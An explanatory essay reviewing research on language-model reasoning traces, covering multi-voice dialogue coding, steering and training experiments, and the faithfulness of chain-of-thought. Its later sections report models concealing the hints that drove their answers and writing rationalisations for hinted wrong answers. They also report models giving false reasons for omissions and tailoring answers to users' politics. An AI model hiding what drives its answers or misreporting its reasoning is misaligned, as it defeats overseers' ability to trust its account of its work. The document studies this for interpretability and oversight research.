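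By the same reasoning, the published table probably contains an error. The adjusted difference between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 in asking is 0.189, so the difference in the asking-and-giving index should be very close to 0.189. The table gives 0.222 for that index and exactly 0.189 for the index of positive and negative roles. The figures for QwQ-32B show the same pattern, so the two rows may be swapped. This would not change the conclusion, because DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B score higher than their counterparts on both indices.

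### From behaviours to voices

Counting objections doesn't reveal how many voices are making them. For that, the judge carried out three further tasks on each trace:

1. It decided how many distinct perspectives the text contained.
2. It described each one. It filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire as if it were that perspective, and wrote a short description of the perspective's expertise.
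3. It went through the text in order and marked where each turn began and which perspective was speaking.

In a trace about a chemistry problem, the judge found five perspectives. One planned, one recalled similar reactions, one tried to picture the molecules, one checked for errors and one monitored the multiple-choice options. In a trace about rewriting a single sentence, the judge found seven. For DeepSeek-V3, it found only one perspective in each of these tasks.

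The questionnaire gives each voice a score from 1 to 5 on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, with two items for each trait. The diversity of a trace on trait j is the standard deviation of its voices' scores:

Pⱼ = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢⱼ − v̄ⱼ)²].

N is the number of voices, vᵢⱼ is the score of voice i and v̄ⱼ is their average score. If three voices score 2, 3 and 4 on agreeableness, the average is 3 and the diversity is √[(1 + 0 + 1)/3], or about 0.82. Scores of 1, 3 and 5 would double it to 1.63. The five voices in the chemistry trace scored 4, 4, 3, 1 and 3, so their diversity is 1.10.

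For expertise, a program turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The formula measures how far the embeddings lie from their average:

E = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (1 − cos(eᵢ, ē))].

Here eᵢ is the embedding for voice i, ē is the average embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If each of three descriptions had a cosine of 0.9 with the average, the diversity would be √0.1, or about 0.32.

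A trace with only one voice scores zero on both measures, so traces with more voices have an automatic advantage. Kim and colleagues controlled for the number of voices when they compared personality. DeepSeek-R1's voices were still more diverse than DeepSeek-V3's in neuroticism (by 0.57), agreeableness (0.30), openness (0.11) and extraversion (0.10), but less diverse in conscientiousness (by 0.29). QwQ-32B differed from its relative in the same directions, by larger amounts.

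The personality scores may largely repeat what the other codes already measure, rather than show a team of contrasting characters. One questionnaire item is about tending to find fault with others. A passage that checks for errors will tend to fit that description, and the "critical verifier" in the chemistry trace got the lowest possible score for agreeableness. Another item is about getting nervous easily, and the voice that struggled to picture the molecules got the highest possible score for neuroticism. A trace that contains some checking and some doubt will therefore look diverse on agreeableness and neuroticism, the two traits with the largest differences.

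### How well the judge agrees with people

Kim and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation. For two raters, the version they used is usually calculated as

ICC(3,1) = (B − E) / (B + E),

where B is the variation between traces and E is the variation left over after allowing for any constant difference between the raters. The judge and a human rater scored .864 for conflict of perspectives, .737 for perspective shifts, .664 for reconciliation and .634 for question and answering. For the four groups of Bales roles, they scored from .666 (giving) to .870 (positive).

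The formula ignores any constant difference between the human's counts and the judge's, so it cannot detect consistent overcounting. If the human counted one, three and five conflicts in three traces and the judge counted four, six and eight, the score would be a perfect 1. The judge may have overcounted here, given how it coded the failed sums.

Length probably raises the scores as well. Long traces contain more of whatever raters count, so two raters could disagree about most individual passages and still agree about which traces have the highest totals. Having both raters mark individual passages would be a stricter test.

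The paper mentions only 80 traces, 30 from the general problems and 50 from the Countdown training. With a sample that small, a score of .634 is compatible with a true value from about .48 to .75. There was also only one human rater, so nobody knows how well two people would agree. If two people also scored around .63 on questions and answers, the category itself would be the problem, and no judge could be expected to do much better.

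People can disagree about this kind of text. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) collected 34 traces from each of two related models and classified each trace's style of reasoning as formal, everyday, mixed or undetermined. It reports kappas between annotators of 0.48 for the reasoning model and 0.29 for the other. These values are modest for a choice among four labels, though kappa isn't directly comparable with the intraclass correlation.

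### Real speakers and a single writer

The strongest evidence that the judge can tell voices apart is still the test on human debates. The judge was slightly better at counting turns than at counting speakers (rank correlations of .89 and .86). It assigned 82% of words to the correct speaker in debates with two speakers and 69% in debates with four. Because the judge uses labels such as "Perspective 1" instead of names, the researchers calculated these percentages by matching labels to speakers in whichever way gave the most agreement. Diversity measured from the judge's descriptions of expertise correlated moderately (.55) with diversity measured from the debaters' biographies. The researchers did not compare the personality scores with any real person's.

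Like the intraclass correlation, a rank correlation does not detect a constant error, so a judge that always counted one speaker too many would score a perfect 1. That error would be minor in a debate among eight people, but it would make a monologue count as a dialogue. The debates included no monologues, so they could not reveal this problem.

A more basic difference is that a debate has a definite number of participants, so the judge's count is either right or wrong, while a trace may have no correct number of perspectives. The judge has to return a number anyway. Similarly, someone who can sort letters from different people by handwriting might also sort one person's neat and hurried notes into two piles. Her success with the letters would show that she can see differences in handwriting, but not that two people wrote the notes.

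The instructions make the judge likely to count too many perspectives. They list words such as "wait", "but" and "actually" as signs of a perspective, along with moves from calculation to verification, and the judge must treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. By these rules, one person who says "Ten cents. No, hang on" and corrects herself, or who checks her own homework, counts as at least two perspectives.

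The judge sometimes finds only one perspective, as it did in DeepSeek-V3's two published traces. But in V3's paragraph about synonyms, it also counted two perspective shifts and a conflict of perspectives, which is strange for a text with one perspective. The judge counts behaviours and voices under separate instructions, and nothing in the procedure makes the two counts consistent.

The counts can still be meaningful, since one writer can express several viewpoints. The judge may detect fairly well when a text moves from one activity to another, and the reasoning models' traces do seem to contain more of these changes. But a writer who works out a sum and then checks it has changed activity without necessarily changing viewpoint.

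No published study appears to have applied this dialogue codebook to people's think-aloud transcripts, where each text has exactly one speaker. Giving the judge such transcripts would be the most useful next test, and the Game of 24 recordings that Wurgaft and colleagues collected would be a good match for the Countdown traces. If the judge found three voices in one person playing the game, three voices in a trace would be unremarkable. It would be much more interesting if the judge usually found one voice in people and three in models.

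### Coding what each sentence does

Other researchers have applied one set of codes to both people and models, but those codes describe the function of a passage, not who might be speaking. The best-known scheme comes from Alan Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher. It divides the work into six kinds of episode: reading the problem, analysing it, planning, implementing the plan, exploring and verifying. Schoenfeld built it on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud about unfamiliar mathematical problems, according to *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), which applies the scheme to the traces of reasoning models.

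Here is one plausible way to code the bat-and-ball solver under all three schemes.

| Words | Conversational behaviour | Bales role | Schoenfeld episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten cents." | None | Gives opinion | Implement |
| "No, hang on, then the bat is a dollar ten and that makes a dollar twenty." | Conflict of perspectives | Disagrees, gives orientation | Verify |
| "Five cents." | Perspective shift | Gives opinion | Implement |

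In the second line, the conversational code implies that one person has objected to another, whereas Schoenfeld's "verify" means only that the speaker has checked an answer. "Verify" requires fewer assumptions and still describes most of what happened. Schoenfeld's scheme would leave something out of a trace containing long arguments for two incompatible approaches, because it has no code for opposition.

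Later work has made the scheme easier to apply to large numbers of traces. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) points out that the first study to use it on language models had not compared one model's pattern of episodes with another's. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trains a classifier on labelled traces from 15 models. The classifier reads each sentence along with the one before it and assigns one of eight labels. The share of episode k in a trace is then

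shareₖ = (tokens in sentences labelled k) / (all tokens in the trace).

The paper uses these shares to examine how traces change when a training method shortens them. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each, the shares of exploring, implementing and verifying barely changed, which suggests that the model did not shorten its traces mainly by skipping checks. Because shares adjust for trace length, they also avoid much of the difficulty with Kim and colleagues' counts.

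*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) recorded 18 people thinking aloud as they solved problems. Two annotators scored each transcript for 28 elements of reasoning as absent, partly present or present. The study kept the lower of the two scores and used the results as a reference while refining the instructions for a language model that codes text. Keeping the lower score reduces false positives but misses some real instances. If each annotator independently spots 80% of the real instances, both will spot only 64%. The method would still be sensible for counting voices, because the main danger there is finding too many.

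A researcher could also use these schemes to test whether the dialogue codes add anything, by coding the same traces both ways and counting how many conflicts of perspective fall in sentences that the other scheme labels as verifying. If nearly all of them do, "conflict" is mostly another name for checking. The remaining conflicts, where the text opposes one view to another rather than simply testing a result, would be a much better place to look for an internal dialogue.

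## Testing whether the dialogue helps produce the answer

A model that checks its work will tend to write "No, that can't be right", and it will also tend to get more answers right. Traces with more dialogue could therefore be more accurate even if the arguing itself contributes nothing. To find out whether dialogue helps, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the answers. They have four main ways to do this:

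- steering, which changes the model's activations while it writes;
- training, which changes the examples the model learns from;
- deletion, which removes an earlier sentence or hides it from the rest of the trace;
- resampling, which has the model write a different sentence at one point and carry on from there.

### Finding something to steer

To steer a model towards conversation, researchers first need a direction in its activations that corresponds to conversation. Kim and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of separate features. If h stands for the activations for one token at a given layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

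h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₃₂₇₆₈d₃₂₇₆₈.

Each d is a fixed direction, each f is how active that feature is at this token, and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where ĥ is the approximation. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises the use of many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. Researchers can often tell what a feature has to do with by looking at the text that activates it, which is much harder to do with the raw numbers.

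Kim and colleagues chose their feature in four steps.

1. They ran a large, general collection of text through the model and gathered about 50 passages that activated each feature.
2. A language model judged whether each passage came from a conversation. The share that did is the feature's conversation ratio.
3. They kept features with a ratio above 50% that usually became active within the first four tokens of a sentence.
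4. From these they picked feature 30939, which a language model had summarised as "a discourse marker for surprise, realization, or acknowledgment".

This feature responds to words like "Oh!". Its conversation ratio is 65.7%, in the 99th percentile, and it is active on only 0.016% of tokens. The researchers chose it because studies of human conversation link surprise to a shift in perspective.

They then steered the model by adding this feature's direction at every token. They tried strengths from −15 to 15, then dropped the two extremes because accuracy fell. A feature that is normally active on one token in thousands was present throughout the trace. Its label describes the text that normally activates it, so the label is only a rough guide to what the model will do when the feature is always on.

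### What the surprise feature changed

The steered model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved 27.1% of 1,024 Countdown puzzles without steering, 54.8% at a steering strength of +10, and 23.8% at −10.

In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a short paragraph, used several numbers it hadn't been given, and got the puzzle wrong. With the surprise feature added, it tried one combination after another, often writing "Wait" and "Another idea", and eventually found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75.

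The steered trace reads more like a conversation, but it is also far longer. A model that works longer on each puzzle will solve more of them, whatever its tone. Kim and colleagues adjusted their counts of conversational behaviour for trace length, but when they compared accuracy between features they adjusted only for the puzzle. A useful control would make the unsteered model work for as many tokens as the steered one.

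The results of steering in the two directions also cast doubt on whether conflict between perspectives drives the gain. The table shows the change from the unsteered model, in percentage points for accuracy and in average instances per trace for the other measures.

| Measure | Feature added (+10) | Feature subtracted (−10) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +27.7 | −3.3 |
| Question and answering | +2.20 | −0.83 |
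| Perspective shift | +1.16 | −0.97 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.06 | −1.35 |
| Reconciliation | +0.42 | −0.05 |
| Verification | +5.82 | −2.30 |
| Backtracking | +0.88 | −1.14 |
| Subgoal setting | +0.62 | −0.17 |
| Backward chaining | +0.81 | −0.35 |

Subtracting the feature removed more conflict than adding it created, yet accuracy fell by only 3.3 points, a drop that a simple calculation suggests chance alone could produce. If accuracy depended mainly on conflict, removing that much of it should have lowered accuracy more. Adding conflict could still help more than removing it hurts, for instance if the puzzles that the unsteered model solves are easy enough to need no debate. The researchers adjusted the table's figures for the four conversational behaviours to account for trace length, but not the last four figures.

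### Random features as a control

Kim and colleagues tested whether any change to the activations would have helped. They steered with 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features raised accuracy by 4.17 percentage points more than the others (95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.8), and the surprise feature did much better than either group. The researchers conclude that conversational dynamics, not arbitrary disturbance, drive the improvement.

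The control makes it unlikely that arbitrary disturbance explains the surprise feature's effect, but it gives weaker evidence that the feature's conversational character does. If a typical conversational feature adds about four points more than a non-conversational one, most of the surprise feature's gain of nearly 28 points must come from something else. However, a feature only needed an above-average ratio to count as conversational, so more strongly conversational features might have produced larger gains.

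The two groups also differed in that only conversational features had to become active near the start of a sentence. The start of a sentence determines whether the model continues, checks or tries something new, so intervening there may have a larger effect whether or not the feature is conversational. Non-conversational features that also act at the start of sentences would have been a better comparison.

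Steering with the surprise feature also activated a wider range of features that a language model had labelled as related to personality or expertise, even after adjustment for trace length. But the model had given those labels to nearly two-thirds of all features, including those for programming terms and financial concepts, so the wider range could simply mean that the text was more varied.

### Conversation or checking

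Verification increased by almost six instances per trace, far more than anything else in the table. Checking could help with Countdown because the model can compare each attempt with the target. The surprise feature may therefore work mainly by making the model check its attempts, with the conversational wording as a by-product.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate the two with a mediation model. In simplified form, it consists of two equations:

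checks = a × steering + error

correct = c × steering + b × checks + error.

Here c is the direct effect of steering, and a × b is the indirect effect through checking. The full statistical model also included other strategies. The estimated direct effect was .228 and the estimated indirect effect was .066, so by this estimate about 22% of the total effect runs through the strategies.

The researchers controlled the steering, so its total effect on accuracy is causal, but they did not control the number of checks. The 22% share therefore assumes that no factor missing from the second equation affects both the checks and the answer. Luck is one such factor, and it distorts b. A run that happens to find the solution early stops after a few checks, while a run that never finds it may make dozens of failed ones. This makes checking look less useful than it is, so the true share could well be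 larger than 22%.

A second mediation model, which compares the reasoning models with the instruction-tuned ones, attributes more than 20% of the accuracy advantage to social behaviour. It assumes that conversation leads to checking. A model in which checking produces conversational wording would generally fit the same correlations equally well. The data don't show which direction is correct, and the researchers chose one based on their theory.

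The coding makes it even harder to separate the effects of verification from those of conflicting perspectives. The judge's instructions give "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification, but the same judge counted a very similar remark about a failed sum as a conflict of perspectives. When one sentence counts as both, no statistical model can identify which of them helped.

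Kim and colleagues suggest that simulated personas may carry out strategies such as verification and backtracking by conversing with each other, so they do not treat checking as a rival explanation. This is reasonable, but it needs evidence that a check phrased as an objection works better than a plain one. They take no position on whether the voices are separate agents, and even such evidence would not show that they are, because a single writer can also benefit from arguing with himself.

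### When only the answer earns a reward

The training experiments avoid pushing a model into an unusual state. When Kim and colleagues trained their small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, they tested it every ten steps on 1,024 puzzles it had not trained on. Conversational behaviour increased even though they rewarded only correct answers and the right format. Questions and answers rose first, followed by conflicts and perspective shifts. Perspective shifts began to decline after about step 160, as the model came to need fewer of them, and reconciliation hardly rose at all.

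Training made these traces more common without rewarding their style, so something about them was associated with success. But verification rose more than any other strategy and closely followed the questions and answers. Reinforcement learning favours whatever appears in successful attempts, whether or not it helps. If the model learned to try more combinations and reject the failures, the judge would record more dialogue even if the conversational phrasing made no difference.

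### Learning from dialogue or from monologue

A second training experiment compared dialogue and monologue directly. The researchers had a larger model write 3,600 conversations about Countdown puzzles, with two, three or four participants. They kept 600 that reached a correct solution and used 500 of those for training. They also generated monologues that correctly solved the same puzzles. They tuned one copy of the small model on the dialogues and another on the monologues, then gave both the same reinforcement learning.

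At step 40, the dialogue-tuned Qwen model solved about 38% of the puzzles and the monologue-tuned one 28%. With 1,024 test puzzles, a ten-point gap is much larger than luck with the puzzles would produce, though training runs can also differ by chance. In a replication with Llama-3.2-3B, the dialogue-tuned model solved 11% and the monologue-tuned one 5% at step 70, rising to 40% and about 18% at step 150.

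Kim and colleagues write in the main text that the dialogue-tuned models improve faster and reach a higher final accuracy, but in the caption to the accuracy curves they write that both kinds of model "eventually converge". Qwen's two curves do finish close together, and the Qwen model with no preliminary tuning also eventually caught up with the dialogue-tuned one. Llama's curves were still far apart at step 150. There is therefore evidence from both Qwen and Llama that dialogue speeds up early learning, but only the Llama results are evidence that it raises final accuracy.

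The published examples suggest that the dialogues and monologues differ in more than format. The researchers attribute any difference in performance to format because both sets contain the same problems and correct answers. But in the example dialogue, one participant reaches 20, another points out that they need 32, and somebody says "Wait, let me recalculate". The monologue goes straight to the answer and verifies it at the end. If these examples are typical, the dialogues trained one model to recover from failed attempts, while the monologues gave the other mostly successful attempts. Reinforcement learning begins with many failed attempts, so training in recovery could by itself explain a faster start.

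The dialogues also begin with descriptions of the participants, such as an extrovert mathematician and an analytical engineer, and the example dialogue is longer than the matching monologue. A fairer test would use four training sets, with dialogues and monologues each written with and without false starts. If monologues containing lines like "That gives 20, but I need 32" worked as well as the dialogues, the benefit would come from training on corrected errors.

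The researchers also tested whether the benefit carried over to another subject. The model tuned on Countdown dialogues learned to spot false political headlines faster than a model with no preliminary tuning, even though the headlines have nothing to do with arithmetic. But the comparison left out the monologue-tuned model, so tuning on any worked solutions might have had the same effect.

### Training a model to use named roles

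For DialogueReason, Shu and colleagues applied their role-based training to QwQ-32B, a much larger model that could already reason well. They rewarded correct answers to mathematics questions and other problems, then tested the model on prompts that joined up to ten separate questions together. A model's score was the share of the individual questions it got right:

accuracy = (correct answers) / (questions in the prompt).

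| Test | QwQ-32B, one question | DialogueReason, one question | QwQ-32B, ten questions | DialogueReason, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 73.1% | 26.7% | 37.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 65.9% | 63.1% | 45.7% | 52.2% |

DialogueReason did slightly worse on single questions and better on long lists of them. If arguing with oneself were generally the best way to solve a hard problem, we would expect it to help on single questions too, since those from AIME, a mathematics competition, are hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

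The gain on long lists of questions may have more to do with organisation than with dialogue. QwQ-32B sometimes answered only the first question, or kept switching between questions without finishing any. DialogueReason invented a new setting and new characters for each question, moving in one case from a "Quantum Café" to a "Theoretical Physics Hall". This probably helped it keep the questions separate, but numbered headings might have done the same. DialogueReason also had extra training that the original QwQ-32B did not, and Shu and colleagues did not compare it with a monologue model given the same training.

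They also cite a 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues, in which structured approaches such as self-debate helped mainly smaller models and could hinder larger ones. This is a good reason to be cautious about the results from Kim's group, whose steering and training experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Changing one sentence at a time

Steering and training change the whole trace, so neither can show whether a particular objection helped. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of single sentences. An older approach is to interrupt the model after each sentence, make it answer immediately, and see how the answer changes. By that measure, calculations matter most. But a decision written twenty sentences earlier may have committed the model to a calculation, and the older approach misses the effect of that earlier sentence.

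Their alternative lets the model finish its work.

1. Take a trace and choose a sentence S.
2. Keep everything before S, and have the model continue from that point 100 times. Each continuation begins with some new sentence T.
3. Discard the continuations in which T means much the same as S. The researchers compared embeddings and kept pairs whose similarity was below the median.
4. Compare the final answers from the remaining continuations with those from 100 continuations that include S.

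They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

importance(S) = Σ p′(a) × log[p′(a) / p(a)].

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a when sentence S is present, and p′(a) is the share without it. Suppose the model gets the right answer 90% of the time with S and 40% without it. If all its errors give the same wrong answer, the importance score of S is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. The score would be zero if S did not change these shares. A high score can mean that S helped or that it led the model away from a correct answer.

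This is a real experiment on the sentence because the text before it is the same in every continuation and the model samples what comes next at random, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a treatment.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences, and a language model sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or reconsidered an earlier step had high importance. Recalled facts and calculations had lower importance, although they made up more than half of the sentences.

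One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each base-16 digit. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The expected accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal. It later found that its two answers disagreed, rechecked its arithmetic and worked out why 20 was wrong.

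The sentence that changed the outcome most started a new calculation, although this resembles a debate between two answers. In a separate analysis, the researchers left the trace intact but stopped later sentences from drawing on an earlier one. Sentence 12, which introduced a recheck of the model's first answer, affected the later sentences that stated and explained the disagreement. Hiding a sentence puts the model in an unnatural situation, and the results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (.20 on average). Still, both methods suggest that reconsidering an answer can influence what follows, at least in these few traces.

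Testing a sentence by changing it alone can also underestimate its importance, because the model may make the same point a few lines later. *Thought Anchors* leaves this problem largely unsolved. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses it by counting how many times researchers must intervene to keep an idea from coming back, and by measuring what happens when the idea is absent from the entire trace.

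Resampling could separate the effect of dissent from the effect of checking better than any experiment so far. A researcher could find places where a model objects to its own answer, generate many alternatives to each objection, and sort them into objections ("No, that can't be right"), neutral checks ("Let me check that") and sentences that simply carry on. If objections and neutral checks led to the right answer equally often, the disagreement would add nothing beyond the checking. A human or an LLM judge would have to do the sorting, because "that is right" and "that is not right" can have very similar embeddings. The researcher would also have to keep objections out of the rest of the trace in the other two groups, because a model that began with a neutral check could object in the next sentence.

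## Testing whether a model's trace shows what it relied on

A trace can help a model reach its answer and still omit what determined that answer. Resampling shows how much a written sentence matters, but it cannot reveal an influence the model never wrote down. To detect such omissions, researchers introduce an influence themselves and check whether the trace mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did in their experiments on people.

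### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues applied this test to language models in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts and found that models rarely mentioned them, even when the features changed the answer. In 2025, Anthropic ran a four-step version of the test on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say D.
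2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to another option, say C. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours C, or some invented metadata that contains the answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to C.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention using the hint.

Averaged across all kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Some hints were meant to be more worrying, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could see the answer. Claude mentioned these hints 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%.

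Models are easier to test this way than people because a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first attempt. But chance still has some effect on its answers, and even an irrelevant extra sentence might change a close decision, so the model can switch to C for reasons unrelated to the hint's content.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 200 answers move to the hinted option and 50 of their traces mention the hint. The raw score is 50/200, or 25%. Now suppose that repeated runs without the hint suggest that 40 of those answers would have moved to the same option anyway. Only 160 answers moved because of the hint, so the corrected score is

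50 / (200 − 40) = 31%.

This is much the same correction that Nisbett and Wilson made. It assumes that all 50 mentions came from the 160 answers that the hint changed. If the other 40 traces mentioned the hint just as often, they would account for ten of the mentions, and the score would be 40/160, which is 25% again. So if 40 answers changed by chance, 31% is the highest possible score, but not necessarily the best estimate.

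Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to be brief. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

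This is a problem for anyone who counts perspectives in traces. A trace could argue for D, object to it, then argue for C and settle on it. A coder would record a conflict and a reconciliation, but neither code would show that the model chose C because of the hint.

Anthropic also tried to make the trace show more of what the model relied on by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems. The idea was that a model that depends more on its trace will put more into it. The rate at which the model mentioned hints rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but then levelled off at only 28% and 20%.

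### Cutting, corrupting and inserting text

Another way to test a trace is to damage it. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, cutting the trace short or adding a mistake should often change the answer. Lanham and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and also tried rewording the reasoning. They found that models could still reach the right answer after the reasoning had been disrupted.

If a mistake planted in the trace doesn't change the model's answer, there are several possible explanations. The model may have settled on its answer before it wrote the trace, in which case the trace was a rationalisation. It may also have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down, or reached the same answer another way. A changed answer is easier to interpret because it shows that the model used the trace, though the trace may still be an incomplete description of how the model reached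 its answer.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted reasoning instead of removing it. They wrote 50 requests for lists in which a model almost always includes a particular item. For example, more than 99% of answers to a request for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century include Albert Einstein. The researchers then began the model's trace with a first-person sentence rejecting that item and let the model continue.

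They used two kinds of sentence. The plausible kind gave a mild reason, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name. The extreme kind rejected Einstein because he was human and added "I HATE HUMAN." The researchers then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. A language model judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows percentages of answers.

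| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason acknowledged, extreme | Reason acknowledged, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The inserted text clearly affected the answers, since without it all three models listed the item more than 99% of the time. But when asked why they had left the item out, they usually gave another reason, such as wanting a range of scientific fields.

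The rates of acknowledgment probably need a correction like the one for planted hints. The paper says the researchers asked the follow-up question only when the model left the item out, but it reports 30,000 follow-ups to 30,000 altered traces. Some of those follow-ups must have come after answers that still listed the item, where the model had no omission to explain. With plausible reasons, DeepSeek-R1 left the item out of 56.4% of its answers, so its rate of acknowledgment among those answers could be as high as 35.3/56.4, or 63%. The correction matters little for the extreme reasons, where its rate would rise only from 5% to 7%.

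The first result may also not apply well to ordinary traces. An explicit instruction to leave out Einstein constrains the answer far more than most of what a model writes while it thinks, so the experiment shows that a trace can control an answer but doesn't show that this usually happens.

The second result is about what the model wrote when questioned afterwards. The real reason was visible at the top of the trace. On this evidence, the trace is a better record than the later explanation, much as people's reports tend to be better during a task than afterwards.

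Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap between traces and final answers. It examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

The true share of cases with no acknowledgment may well be higher than 11.8%, because the search counted words like "source", "sequence" and "evaluation" as acknowledgment, and a model could easily use these while working on the question itself. But such false matches would have to be very common to reverse the finding that traces reveal more than answers do.

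### Disagreement over what counts as a mention

Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1 is far below the 94.8% in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026). The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Young also scored one set of traces in three ways to test how much of such a difference could come from the counting method.

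The same 12 models produced the traces while answering 498 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, each with five kinds of misleading hint. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model changed its answer to the hinted option. The first method searched each trace for 38 word patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then passed the traces without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

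The share of traces classified as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with the word patterns, 82.6% with the patterns and the panel, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. The gap between the panel method and Claude was much larger for some kinds of hint than for others.

| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert favours the answer | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
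| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading information reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| The answer was leaked or stolen | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

For hints from an expert, the two methods agreed on 56.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 53.7% by chance, which is why kappa is close to zero. In 883 of the 885 cases where they disagreed, the panel method found an acknowledgment and Claude did not.

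A trace might include the line "The professor suggested C, but let me work it out," followed by an argument for C. This matches the word patterns for an acknowledgment because it mentions the professor. A stricter judge could count it as an omission because the trace presents C as the result of independent work. Both readings are defensible. A mention is enough for a reader who only wants to know that a hint was present, but a reader who wants to know why the model chose C needs the trace to give the hint as the reason.

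The choice of method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 by the panel method, at 98.9%, but seventh according to Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. A ranking of models by honesty is therefore of little use unless several methods give roughly the same order.

The 74.4% figure for the word patterns is uncertain. It matches the paper's breakdown by model, but the breakdown by kind of hint gives about 82%. The figures for the other two methods are consistent in both breakdowns, so the comparison between them is safer. Young does not claim that either of these two methods is correct, and the study has no human judgments to compare them with.

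Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, used the stricter criterion, counting a trace only if it stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's apparent preference. In one scenario, the model had to respond to a county vote on resettling refugees after seeing signs that the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers varied whether those signs came from the user's message or from a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. They also varied whether a summary stated the preference or the model had to infer it from raw material.

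All 15 models stated the decision more often when the preference was explicit, and more often when it came in the user's message than when it came from a tool. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. A second judge gave higher rates for every model but reproduced the main findings. A judge that is too strict or too lenient overall can evidently still give a useful comparison between two conditions within one model.

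This study has a weakness too, since answers matched the user's apparent preference in only 43% to 58% of the cases counted, depending on the condition. Each question had two sides and the cues pointed to both equally often, so an answer that ignored the cue could still often match it. The researchers reduced this problem by leaving out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue. But some statements are probably missing because the cue did not influence the answer.

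### Testing the tests

It would be better to check each method against traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on detecting unfaithful traces, defines a faithful trace as one that describes the computation that caused the answer. Nobody can directly observe whether a trace does this, so researchers have to construct cases, for instance by planting a decisive hint that the trace leaves out, or ask experts to examine traces one at a time.

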